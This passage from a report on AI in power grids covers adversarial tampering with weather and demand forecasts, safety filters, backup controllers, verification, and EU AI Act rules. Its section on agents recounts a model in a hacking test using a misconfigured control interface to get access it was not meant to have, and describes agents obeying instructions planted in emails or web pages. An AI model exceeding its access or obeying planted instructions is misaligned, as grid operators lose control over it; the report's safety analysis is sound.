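The forecast errors behind those blackouts and shortages were accidents, and the reserve rule assumes that large errors occur by chance. Someone who tampers with a forecast can choose the hour and direction of the error, and would aim for the hours with the least spare capacity.

### A suspected case at a Paris airport

In April 2026, readings from a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped suddenly on two evenings. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user of the betting site Polymarket won $14,000 after the first jump, and that a user won $20,000 after the second. On 15 April the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch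 after surge in Polymarket bets*. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering. At the time of these reports, nobody had confirmed the cause.

The temperature jumps were easy to notice. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, received an automatic alert about what he called "an isolated jump, at one single station" (*France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, The Spokesman-Review). Members of a French weather association flagged the first jump the same evening, but the winning bet still paid out. An automatic system that acts on a reading within minutes, such as a battery controller, could likewise do harm before anyone questions the reading.

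False readings from one thermometer would probably have little effect on a global weather model, which draws on satellites, aircraft and thousands of other stations. Local demand forecasts are more vulnerable. If a demand model took a simple average of 49 stations, the number ERCOT uses in Texas, an error of 5 °C at one of them would change the average by 0.1 °C. If the model relied on a single airport, its temperature input would be wrong by the full 5 °C. The sea breeze at Adelaide Airport in 2017 may have misled AEMO's demand forecast in much the same way.

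### Small changes chosen to mislead a weather model

Researchers have tested a subtler kind of tampering, called an "adversarial attack", on AI weather models. The attacker calculates which small changes to a model's input would shift its output the most. These changes can shift the output far more than random errors of the same size.

Suppose 10,000 temperature readings influence tomorrow's forecast for one city, and changing any one of them by 1 °C moves the forecast by 0.001 °C. If each reading has a random error of 0.1 °C, most of the errors cancel and the forecast typically moves by 0.01 °C. If someone chooses the direction of each error so that they all push the forecast the same way, it moves by 1 °C. With n equally influential readings, chosen errors move the forecast √n times as far as random errors of the same size typically do. Real weather models are not this simple, but the example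 shows why a model can pass a test with random noise and still be vulnerable to tampering.

In the best-known study, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) made the GenCast ensemble forecast hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain that were not coming. They changed less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, about as much as one weather satellite supplies, and report that the changes were statistically indistinguishable from natural noise. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for the EU's Destination Earth programme, says the method could also hide real extreme weather. For a grid, a hidden cold spell would usually be worse than an invented one, which would mostly waste money on reserve power.

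In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, FourCastNet. They first changed the starting state without any limit, and made a 24-hour forecast closer to the weather of four days later than to the weather that actually occurred. This is weak evidence by itself, because any model will give a different forecast from a different starting state, and the researchers accept that a meteorologist could easily notice the changes. Stronger evidence comes from their tests that changed only temperature, or only conditions over South America, and still shifted the forecast substantially.

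They contrast this with an earlier finding that random noise barely changed FourCastNet's forecasts. But the earlier test compared the original forecast with the average of many noisy ones. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks.

A third group started from the decision that an attacker might want to influence. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, steered a GraphCast forecast of Hurricane Maria's track towards a region with many oil refineries. They considered attacks on the data entering the weather model and on the finished forecast on its way to the storm-tracking software. The second kind is easy to overlook, because a power company downloads its forecasts, and checks on thermometers or satellites would not reveal that someone had altered the file after the model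 produced it.

All three groups assumed that the attacker fully knows the weather model's internal workings. Mahendran and colleagues call this realistic because most leading AI weather models are public. But an attacker would also need a way to alter the live data, which would usually mean breaching a satellite, a transmission link or a data centre.

### Demand forecasts are easier to reach

An attacker could mislead a grid operator by altering the temperatures that go into the demand forecast, without tampering with the weather model. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) considered an attacker who knew nothing about the demand model or the grid and needed only to change the temperatures that a utility receives from an online weather service. They found that this attacker could push the demand forecast in either direction, which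 could raise operating costs or lead to cuts in supply.

In a related study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), changing temperature data by at most 1 °F (0.6 °C) moved a neural network's forecast of Swiss demand by more than 500 MW in some hours, or roughly 7 percent of the country's average demand of about 7 GW. Changes of up to 5 °F (2.8 °C) caused errors of more than 1,200 MW. The altered temperatures still looked much like the originals.

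In Hong and Lee's Californian test, by contrast, random temperature errors of about 2 °C hardly changed one model's average error. The two results are not directly comparable, because this one is an average and the other describes the worst hours of a different, older model. Even so, they are a good reason not to treat a test with random errors as a test of security against deliberate tampering.

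A 500 MW error does not necessarily cause a shortage, because reserve exists to cover such errors. But the Swiss study also gives an example in which the false forecast leaves the running plants unable to raise their output fast enough.

### What the usual checks would catch

Weather services already screen their observations, mainly because instruments break. They reject impossible values and sudden jumps, and compare each reading with neighbouring stations and a recent short forecast. Suppose a thermometer and the short forecast each have a typical error of 1 °C. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 °C, so a check that rejects anything beyond three standard deviations has a limit of 4.2 °C. It would probably catch a false jump of 5 °C like the one in Paris, but almost never a false change of 0.5 °C.

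Small changes at many stations are harder to detect. The service checks readings against a short forecast, which can itself be wrong by 0.5 °C across a whole region, and it could not easily tell that ordinary error from tampering that shifted every reading by 0.5 °C. Across 100 stations with independent errors of 1 °C, averaging should reduce the stations' error to about 0.1 °C, but it would not reduce the forecast's regional error. Careful checks also take time, and a weather centre has to issue its forecast on schedule.

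Data assimilation gives some further protection. If the short forecast and a thermometer are equally reliable, assimilation gives each half the weight, so a reading falsified by 1 °C moves the starting state by 0.5 °C, and accurate readings nearby reduce that further. The FourCastNet and GraphCast tests changed gridded data directly, which skips this step and makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. This protection could shrink, because ECMWF is researching AI models that forecast directly from observations, without assimilation. Such a model would need other ways to limit the influence of a false reading.

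An attacker could feed the same false observations to a physics-based model, but would find it harder to work out which changes to make. Neural networks are built so that a computer can calculate how each input affects the output, because training depends on that calculation. Mahendran and colleagues consider it too expensive to do the same for a physics-based model. They may be underestimating a well-funded state, because weather centres have long calculated which small changes grow fastest in their own physics-based models to build ensembles.

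The white paper's proposed defences all have drawbacks. Developers can train a model on tampered examples, but this may make its forecasts worse, because small differences in the atmosphere sometimes lead to very different weather and the model should not learn to ignore them. Using several models makes an attack harder, since changes that distort one model's forecast may not distort the others. The best check on an AI forecast is probably a physics-based one. A large difference between the two would give an operator a reason to hold more reserve while someone checked the data, though it would not prove tampering.

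An attacker could also tamper with training data. Mahendran and colleagues think this is impractical for the large weather models, because ERA5 is so well documented that changes would be easy to detect. Tampering would also affect only future models. The risk seems higher for a utility that regularly retrains a small model on data from its own meters and weather masts, since few outsiders would have a copy of the data to check against.

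### From possible to likely

A deliberate test shows that a failure is possible. It cannot show how likely the failure is, because the researchers gave themselves access that an attacker would first have to gain. The chance of harm in a given year is roughly

chance that someone tries × chance that they get access × chance that nobody notices in time × chance that the grid has too little to spare

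where each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened. The tests mostly inform the third term. Whether an attacker's chance of access is 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, the tests would have given the same results.

Mahendran and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had observed such an attack on a working forecasting system. But a successful attack would look like an ordinary bad forecast, so one may have gone unnoticed. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion at the American weather agency NOAA that compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite imagery, though that was much cruder than a hidden change to the data. Profit may be a more likely motive than sabotage. A trader who knows that tomorrow's demand forecast is too low can make money from the error without causing a blackout.

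The worst case is an attack that blacks out a large part of a country. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research institute GovAI, examines how AI might help someone cause $100 billion in damage this way. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. Such a blackout would total 700 million person-days without power, which implies about 70,000 for the largest past attack, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours. The Iberian blackout affected about half as many people as GovAI's scenario, and most of them had power again within a day.

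GovAI considered two routes to the $100 billion scenario: damaging critical equipment, or setting off a cascading blackout and then prolonging it. It found no single technical obstacle that AI might remove. The limiting factor appears to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already have this ability, but outside a war the risk of retaliation gives them strong reasons not to use it. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards specific to it, and that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look easier, may be a more useful threshold.

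Tampering with a forecast shared by many operators could overcome part of this constraint, because one false input would reach all of them at once. But a false forecast doesn't destroy transformers, and operators can see the real weather as soon as it arrives. They might then need hours to start enough plants, as in South Australia, but are unlikely to need a week. Tampering with forecasts is therefore a much more plausible cause of high prices or a short emergency than of a catastrophe on GovAI's scale.

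### Why an agent's tools matter

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans its own steps and uses software tools to carry them out. It may use those tools in ways nobody intended. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking test in which the target system failed to start. The model, o1, scanned the test network and found a control interface that a misconfiguration had left open. It used this interface to start a new copy of the target and read the answer from the logs.

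The model was working on a hacking task, so this single case is weak evidence of how often an assistant that sorts alarms would misbehave. But it shows that an agent can find and use an opening its testers missed. GovAI's argument depends on coordination being difficult, so it would be weaker if agents could coordinate attacks on many targets by themselves.

A forecasting network cannot exceed its permissions in this way, because it only converts one grid of numbers into another and cannot log in to a computer or send a command. If the software that reads a forecast for a 1,000 MW wind farm rejects anything below zero or above 1,000 MW, an accepted forecast cannot be wrong by more than 1,000 MW. Such an error can still be serious, especially if thousands of batteries follow the same forecast, but engineers can calculate its largest effect in advance.

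No similar calculation exists for an agent that can run programs, edit files and use passwords, because nobody can list everything it might do. Most of the control-room assistants described earlier only give advice or work on simulated grids, which limits the harm as long as they really are separated from live equipment. In the o1 test, a single misconfigured interface gave the model access it was not meant to have.

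Attackers can tamper with agents too. A forecasting network takes only numbers as input, while an agent may read emails, maintenance logs and web pages, and may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in them. If the agent also has a password to the dispatch system, the attacker could act on that system through the agent without having to break into it.

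## Engineering safeguards before a model is allowed to act

Engineers cannot rule out bad forecasts caused by rare weather, software faults or tampering, but they can limit the harm they do to equipment and test those limits before connecting the model. The most direct limit is a safety filter, a separate program that changes or blocks any controller command that would break a stated rule.

### How a safety filter works

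Suppose an AI controller asks a battery to discharge at 80 MW, but the battery's power line has only 50 MW of spare capacity. A safety filter sends the permitted command closest to the request, which is 50 MW. If the controller asks for 30 MW, the filter passes the command through unchanged. The grid company can therefore keep most of the AI's choices without needing to understand how the AI makes them.

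With more than one device, engineers have to define "closest", and they usually choose the smallest sum of squared changes. For example, the battery might share a line with a solar farm, and the line might have room for 100 MW. If the controller requests 80 MW from the battery and 40 MW from the solar farm, the filter cuts each by 10 MW. Cutting only the battery, by 20 MW, would also have respected the limit and saved more energy for the evening, but the filter doesn't account for this unless engineers write it into the rules.

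Frequency and voltage are harder to limit than the flow on a line, because a command changes them over several seconds. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, built a filter for both. They express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, with a permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05, and define

h = (voltage − 0.95) × (1.05 − voltage)

This quantity is positive inside the band and zero at its edges. In the simplest version of the method, the filter accepts only commands for which

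rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The voltage can move quickly in the middle of the band but has to slow down as it approaches an edge. If the equipment can always deliver such a command, the voltage never leaves the band.

Often the equipment cannot keep the grid within every limit, so Albustami and colleagues let the filter break a limit, at a high penalty, when no available command would respect it. They simulated the loss of a generator on a small grid with four generators. The frequency left its permitted band of ±0.5 hertz both with and without the filter, but the filter made the dip smaller. On a 39-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect), they raised demand by 15 percent in one second. The filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but did not prevent it. When they raised demand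 by 20 percent over two seconds, the voltage collapsed without the filter. With the filter, the grid kept running until the end of the test, though its voltage was outside the permitted band for part of the time.

These results support using a filter, but not relying on it alone. The filter monitored voltage at only seven of the 39 buses, because it can act only where there is a generator, and some generator buses were outside the band from the start. Its calculations usually finished within the 20 milliseconds available, but the slowest took 87 milliseconds, and they would probably be slowest when the grid was changing fastest.

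### When one forecast error reaches both the controller and the filter

A filter needs to know the limit it enforces, and for a power line that limit can depend on the weather. A wire heats up as it carries current, and if it gets too hot it sags towards the ground or loses strength. At a steady temperature, the heat going in equals the heat coming out:

current² × resistance + heat from the sun = heat lost to the wind + heat radiated away

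A power line's rating is the current at which the wire reaches its highest safe temperature. A fixed rating assumes a hot day with little wind, while a weather-dependent rating uses the present or forecast weather.

Wind affects the permitted current most. If we ignore sunshine and radiation, the heat lost to a crosswind grows roughly with the square root of the wind speed, so the permitted current grows with the fourth root of the wind speed. If the real wind is half as strong as forecast, the true rating is about 16 percent lower than the calculated one.

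Suppose the line in the battery example already carries 150 MW, and a forecast wind of 4 metres per second gives it a rating of 200 MW, which leaves the 50 MW of room. The same forecast shows strong wind continuing all night, so the controller requests 80 MW of discharge to make space in the battery for cheap wind power. But the real wind is only 2 metres per second, so the line's true rating is 168 MW and it has room for only 18 MW. The filter works as designed and cuts the request to 50 MW, which overloads the line by 19 percent. The same forecast error led the controller to request the discharge and the filter to allow too much of it.

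A better filter would take its rating from a source that the forecast cannot affect, such as a sensor that measures the temperature or sag of the wire. Lines take minutes to heat up, so the filter could use the sensor's readings to correct the command before the wire became dangerously hot. One sensor may not be enough, because the hottest section sets the limit for the whole line, and that section may be in a sheltered valley several kilometres from the sensor. If the sensor fails, the filter should return to the fixed rating. With a fixed rating of 160 MW, the battery could discharge only 10 MW, so the owner would lose some income whenever the sensor was out of service.

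Operators have to base tomorrow's ratings on a forecast, because sensors only measure current conditions. They could use the low end of the forecast range for wind speed instead of the middle. In this example, a low end of 2 metres per second would have given the correct limit.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A filter checks one command at a time, so a series of permitted commands can still do harm. Discharging 50 MW all afternoon might never overload the line, but it would leave the battery empty by evening. Engineers also need a way to switch control from the AI to a simple backup they already trust. For a battery, the backup might hold the charge until 6 p.m., then discharge at a steady rate and adjust output only when grid frequency drifts from its target. The battery would earn less than it would under the AI, but an engineer could work through every case of the backup's behavior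 on paper.

Deciding when to switch is harder. Stewart and colleagues recommend switching when the AI's outputs fall outside their expected bounds or its reported confidence is low. They also describe "watchdog" programs, which some utilities use to track the quality of the AI's input data and how long the AI takes to respond. Response time can matter as much as accuracy. In one of their examples, a battery should react within one second, but its data takes five seconds to arrive.

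Low confidence is a weak trigger by itself, because a model can be confident and wrong, like the model of data centre demand described earlier. A watchdog should also use evidence from outside the model:

- the newest weather or meter data is older than a set limit
- measured wind or demand is outside the forecast range
- the AI forecast differs widely from a physics-based one
- the battery holds less energy than the evening requires
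- the filter has had to change a large share of recent commands

A sensitive trigger will sometimes switch when nothing is wrong. If a watchdog compares forecast and measured wind every five minutes, and switches when they differ by more than three standard deviations, normally distributed errors alone would set it off about 0.8 times a day. A wider threshold reduces false alarms but delays the switch when there is a real fault.

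Switching to the backup controller too late can make it useless. If the AI has run the battery down to 40 MWh by 5 p.m., no backup controller can supply 80 MW for four hours from 6 p.m. The backup has to take over while there is still time to recharge, or the battery's own controls have to reserve some energy that the AI cannot use.

Switching to the backup could also cause a disturbance. If a thousand batteries use the same watchdog and data feed, losing that feed could make them all change output in the same second. A random delay of up to a few minutes for each battery would spread the change out. The backup should run on equipment at the site so that it still works if communications fail.

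### Formal verification

Simulation tests a controller on the cases that someone thought to include, while formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the controller's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range.

For a neural network, the verification software builds the proof layer by layer. Suppose one unit computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x and y can each be anything between 0 and 1, the result must be between 0 and 2. The software passes that range to the next layer and continues to the output. The calculated ranges usually become wider than the true ranges, so the software may fail to prove a condition that is true. It can then split the input ranges into smaller ones and try again, which takes more computing.

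Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied this to neural networks that compute the cheapest settings for power plants. They tested grids with 57 to 793 buses and let each customer load vary from 60 to 100 percent of its nominal value. They also used a fast version of the proof during training to penalize networks with bad worst cases.

The researchers report that they are the first to verify all the operating limits of such networks on large grids. By "verify" they mean that the software calculated a ceiling on how badly the networks could break the limits, not that it proved the networks always respect them. For the networks that set plant output and voltage, the new training lowered the ceiling on violations of plant output limits by at least 55 percent. It lowered the ceiling on generator voltage violations to at most 0.1 of normal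 voltage, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. A violation of 0.1 would be as large as the entire band from 0.95 to 1.05 in the filter study, so these networks would still need a filter after them.

The method could not check line flows for those networks, because a conventional program calculates the flows afterwards. The researchers also built networks that predict the voltage at every bus, which lets the software check everything. But these predictions do not exactly balance supply and demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent across the system, which would be about 132 MW on the 793-bus grid at full nominal load.

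The range of inputs limits the proof just as much. The proof would not apply if a heatwave pushed demand to 103 percent of nominal. It also would not apply after a line failure, because it assumes a fixed network. Operators should compare the verified range with the conditions in which they most need the controller.

Albustami and colleagues verified the dynamics of a complete grid, including how its generators respond, but under much milder conditions. They proved that voltage on the four-generator grid and frequency on the 39-bus grid stayed within limits when demand rose by 2 percent in less than a second and stayed within 1 percent of the forecast. The proofs cover 1.5 and 2.5 seconds of operation, while one dispatch step lasts 300 seconds. A preliminary attempt to prepare the model for a 140-bus grid did not finish in a practical time. The theory also leaves out protection equipment,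 which drove much of the Iberian blackout.

*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) handles the same growth in computing by proving its results on small grids and checking medium-sized ones with samples. It argues that success in both makes a guarantee for the medium-sized grids "almost" assured, which may be reasonable engineering judgement but is not a proof.

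When engineers can't prove that a model is safe, they usually learn more by deliberately searching for bad cases than by testing at random. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off when the lines might start a wildfire. An exact calculation took more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, too long for next-day decisions, so a fast neural network is attractive. The researchers searched for the inputs that would lead the networks to cut off the most customers, even after operators had adjusted the power plants as well as possible.

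The researchers tested twelve networks, four on each of three grids. Each time, the search found a worse case than 100 random samples did, though 100 samples is not many. The loss of supply was 2.6 to 3.6 times as large as the worst random result on the 24-bus grid, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as large on the 118-bus grid. The slowest search took about 30 seconds. On the 14-bus grid, the search found a worst case that engineers might not have tried, which combined high demand for ordinary power with low demand for reactive power. High reactive demand is usually the greater worry, but the researchers suggest that low reactive demand led the network to switch off more lines.

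The search gives a lower bound on the worst case, because it may have missed a worse one. A proof like that of Giraud and colleagues gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, an operator knows the worst case fairly well. Neither method covers forecast errors unless the engineers include them in the range of inputs.

### Prediction intervals and what they guarantee

Engineers therefore need a defensible range of forecast errors. Conformal prediction is a popular way to calculate one from a forecasting system's past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape.

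Take 99 past forecasts that the model did not train on, and list the sizes of their errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is equally likely to fall in any position among the resulting 100, the chance that it is no larger than the 90th on the list is at least 90 percent. The forecast plus or minus that error is therefore a 90 percent interval. In general, with n past errors and an acceptable miss rate α, the right position on the list is

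(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Setting a limit that errors will rarely exceed takes a long record of past errors. For the 0.3 percent chance of shortage in the earlier reserve example, this formula requires at least 333 past errors, and with that many, the limit is the largest of them. If the engineers count one error a day, collecting them takes 11 months. Counting hourly errors would not shorten this by much, because 24 bad hours in one storm are closer to one independent observation than to 24.

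The guarantee depends on the next day being interchangeable with the days in the record. A change of season, a new weather model or a record heatwave can all break that condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to all days taken together, not to the difficult days on their own. Suppose 2 percent of days have extreme weather, and the interval is right on 91 percent of the others. The interval can then be right on only 41 percent of the extreme days and still be right on 90 percent of days overall. The storm outage forecasts described earlier had this problem in tropical cyclones.

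Engineers can widen the intervals when recent outcomes have fallen outside them, as in the data centre study. This helps with slow changes such as growing demand, but a cold front may pass before the correction starts. Engineers can also calculate a separate interval for extreme days, although there may be too few such days to support a high level of coverage.

An interval can also reach its target coverage by being too wide, or by being centred on a forecast that is too high, like the Californian demand forecasts that Hong and Lee called "fake safety". A buyer should check for both and convert the percentage to hours. The reserve measure in that study covers 99.5 percent of hours, which leaves out about 44 hours a year, when a power shortage is most likely.

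### Human approval as a safeguard

Requiring a person to approve each action may help with many of these problems, but only if the person rejects bad advice. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice too readily "automation bias". In flight-simulator experiments, people using a usually reliable automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though instruments in view showed the correct readings.

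Flying a simulator is different from running a grid, but the Ohio operators in 2003 behaved similarly when they trusted alarm software that showed no alarms over warnings they received by phone. The South Australian controllers in 2017 doubted their software because they had a second indication of demand. Two incidents prove little about operators, but they suggest that independent information matters more than the formal right to intervene.

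Operators can have sensible reasons for accepting an AI's advice. Suppose an AI is right 99 percent of the time, and an operator catches 60 percent of its mistakes but also rejects 2 percent of its good advice. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the operator rejects 60 bad ones and 198 good ones, so about three-quarters of the rejections are wrong. After a few months, the operator and the managers may conclude that approving everything is better. All 100 mistakes would then get through, instead of the 40 that the operator already misses.

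Stewart and colleagues also warn that people who no longer do a task may lose the ability to do it, or to recognise when the AI is doing it badly. This is plausible, but it rests on their judgement, not on an experiment with grid operators. It also conflicts with another of their recommendations, that an AI in difficulty could hand control back to people, as an aircraft's autopilot does. Operators would then take over in difficult conditions with little recent practice. A simple automatic backup would be safer for fast decisions, and regular shifts with the AI switched off would help operators stay ready for slow ones.

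The screen design may help too. Stewart and colleagues want the screen to show the AI's confidence, the main reasons for its advice and any uncertainty. Their example is a message explaining that the AI changed a voltage regulator's setting because high load had pushed the voltage at one point past its threshold. But if the load reading is wrong, the explanation repeats the error and could make the bad advice more convincing. Showing a second forecast from a different kind of model next to the latest measurements would give the operator something to check the advice against.

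A grid company can measure how well operator approval works by planting wrong advice in training sessions. If operators catch all of 30 planted mistakes, the company can be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than about 10 percent of similar ones. Even then, approval is best treated as one imperfect layer of protection, particularly because people who know they are being tested may pay closer attention.

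### How little shadow mode can prove

Before giving the AI any authority, a company can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data but does not act. Stewart and colleagues suggest doing this for some months, then letting people approve its advice, and finally allowing it to act alone in specific functions. Their example of a condition for that last step is that the AI's advice has proved correct 99 percent of the time.

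An accuracy of 99 percent would be a low standard for a controller that makes frequent decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about three would be mistakes. Most of these might be harmless, but accuracy does not measure how serious the worst ones are.

Serious failures are rarer, and shadow mode is a slow way to rule them out. If failures occur at an average rate of λ a year, and days are alike and independent, the chance of seeing none in T years is

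e^(−λT)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that failures occur less than once every ten years on average, the company needs a 30-year trial with no failures. If the true rate were 0.1 failures per year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be just under 5 percent. If one failure occurs during the trial, the trial must last about 47 years to support the same claim.

| Trial without a failure | What it supports with 95 percent confidence |
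|---|---|
| 6 months | Fewer than one failure every 2 months |
| 1 year | Fewer than one every 4 months |
| 3 years | Fewer than one a year |
| 30 years | Fewer than one in 10 years |

Running the software at 30 sites for a year provides much less than 30 years of evidence if the sites use the same weather model and experience the same winter. Their errors are correlated, so they could all fail in the same cold spell. The developers will also probably update the model long before 30 years have passed, and each major update makes the earlier record less relevant.

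Shadow mode also leaves out the effects of the AI's own actions. A simulated battery discharge does not heat the line, change the price or cause other batteries to respond.

Companies can learn faster by testing on the days when serious failures are most likely. If such failures happen only in extreme weather, and a region has five days of it a year, then replaying 150 separate extreme days from the archives gives roughly as much evidence as a 30-year trial. This works only if serious failures really are confined to extreme weather, and if neither the weather model nor the controller was trained on those days. Developers would need to withhold some of the worst storms and heatwaves from training, which they may be reluctant to do because such examples are scarce and valuable. Targeted searches like that of Chevalier and colleagues can add conditions missing from the archives.

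The remaining uncertainty is a reason to increase the AI's authority gradually. A company might let it control 5 MW of a 100 MW battery for the first winter, then 20 MW, then more. This limits the damage from mistakes while the company learns how often they occur, though it doesn't make them less likely. Each increase should require evidence from difficult weather, because a mild winter without incident shows very little. Small trials also cannot reveal oscillations that appear only when many batteries respond together, so the grid operator would have to study those separately and limit the total battery capacity under AI control.

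### A short safety case for one battery

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a 100 MW battery stores 400 MWh, and the grid operator relies on it for 80 MW from 6 to 10 p.m., a total of 320 MWh. An AI controller uses a weather forecast to decide when to charge and discharge, and no person approves each decision. The owner wants a safety case showing that the AI will neither overload the line nor leave the grid short of power in the evening.

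| Claim | Evidence needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The battery will not overload its line | Tests of the filter, with a rating from sensors on the line and a fixed rating if they fail | The sensors may miss the hottest section |
| The backup takes over in time | Trials in which engineers cut the data feed, freeze it and supply false readings | Engineers may not think of every fault |
| The AI cannot use the last 160 MWh before 6 p.m. | A limit in the battery's own controls, tested on site | The charge meter may be wrong |
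| **Weakest claim: forecast errors will not leave the battery short of the other 160 MWh** | Prediction intervals, replays of withheld extremes and shadow mode | The record contains few extreme days and none beyond the record |
| The battery will not worsen swings on the grid | Simulations with other batteries and a limit on how fast its output can change | Other owners may change their software |
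| Staff can stop the AI | Regular drills, including at night | Drills may not resemble a real emergency |

Engineers can test most of these claims by creating the fault and watching the response. They cannot create a record cold spell, so the claim about forecast errors depends on extrapolation. More months of ordinary operation would hardly strengthen that claim. The claim about swings is also hard to support, because part of the evidence belongs to other companies.

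The owner can make the case depend less on the weakest claim. With 160 MWh protected, a completely wrong forecast would leave the evening short by at most 160 MWh, or 40 MW for four hours. The grid operator could hold 40 MW of other reserve for those hours. At the earlier price of $30 per megawatt per hour, this would cost $4,800 an evening, or about $1.75 million a year. Alternatively, the owner could protect the full 320 MWh and leave the AI only 80 MWh to trade with. The evening supply would then not depend on the forecast, and the owner can compare the lost trading income with the cost of the reserve.

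## What laws and standards require of AI in electricity systems

A battery owner who prepares a safety case like the one above will probably do more than any AI law requires. Electricity rules mostly set requirements for how well a grid performs, whatever software runs it. The European Union's AI Act requires evidence about the AI system itself, but only for a narrow group of systems. Most other official documents on AI in electricity are voluntary.

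| Rule | Binding? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Technical file, test results, automatic logs, human oversight |
| EU rules on grid operation | Yes | Reserve that would have covered past imbalances |
| North American reliability and security standards | Yes, for the companies they cover | Measured performance, studies, certified staff, security records |
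| Security agencies' guidance on AI in industrial control | No | Risk assessment, testing, fail-safe arrangements |
| British regulator's AI guidance | No, though licences and grid codes bind | Clear responsibility, risk assessment, explainable decisions |
| IEC 61508, on safety equipment | Only where a law, regulator or contract adopts it | Traceable design and low rates of dangerous failure |

### When the EU treats grid AI as high-risk

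The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI used as a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this term to cover only AI that directly protects people or the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by triggering a safe stop. Software that only informs staff or improves efficiency does not qualify. To qualify, the AI must also be used by a company that a national government has identified as critical under a separate EU law.

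The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy.

Some of the draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. It classifies AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not AI that warns a control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads. The Commission reasons that the warning system does not act by itself and that a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which were the problem in Ohio in 2003.

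The Commission also states that human involvement does not change whether a use is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person approve the AI's output.

### Three cases under the draft

The first case is a general weather forecast sold to farmers, airlines and power companies. It falls outside the high-risk rules because classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, and this forecast has no protective role on a grid. The classification could change if a grid company built the forecast into software that protects a power line from overheating, because the Commission would assess the combined system as a whole. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that gives an existing AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

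A load forecast used for unit commitment is the clearest of the three cases. The Commission lists demand forecasting for grid optimisation as outside the high-risk category because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead companies, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but considers the link between the forecast and the harm too indirect. By that reasoning, an AI forecast that repeated the forecast errors seen in Winter Storm Elliott or South Australia would fall outside the high-risk rules.

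The draft gives no example of a closed-loop battery controller. If the AI only decides when to charge and discharge for profit, it is probably an optimisation tool, not a safety component. If it also disconnects overheating cells, it probably is a safety component. The owner would still have to be a critical entity. Companies that provide energy storage can qualify, but a government might not identify all of them as critical.

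It is hard to say whether a trading controller counts as a safety component if it has no protective role but could damage equipment if it failed. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes two ways for a system to qualify, through its purpose or through the consequences of its failure. The Commission's chapter on infrastructure seems to rule out the second, because it requires a protective function. A court could still accept it. The Commission itself classes an AI traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause accidents and obstruct ambulances.

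The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, also narrowed the term "safety component". *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, says the term excludes systems used only to assist people or optimise performance, unless their failure would be dangerous. But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* places the change in a new Article 6(1a), which applies from August 2028. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts start on the same date, so the change may not affect the test for electricity.

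A backup can also keep an AI system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission would consider whether a separate system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This gives owners a reason to install independent protection. But in the earlier power-line example, the controller and its safety filter both erred because they used the same wrong wind forecast. A regulator should therefore check what data the backup uses before accepting it as a reason to exempt the AI system from the high-risk requirements.

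### What a high-risk system must document, test and log

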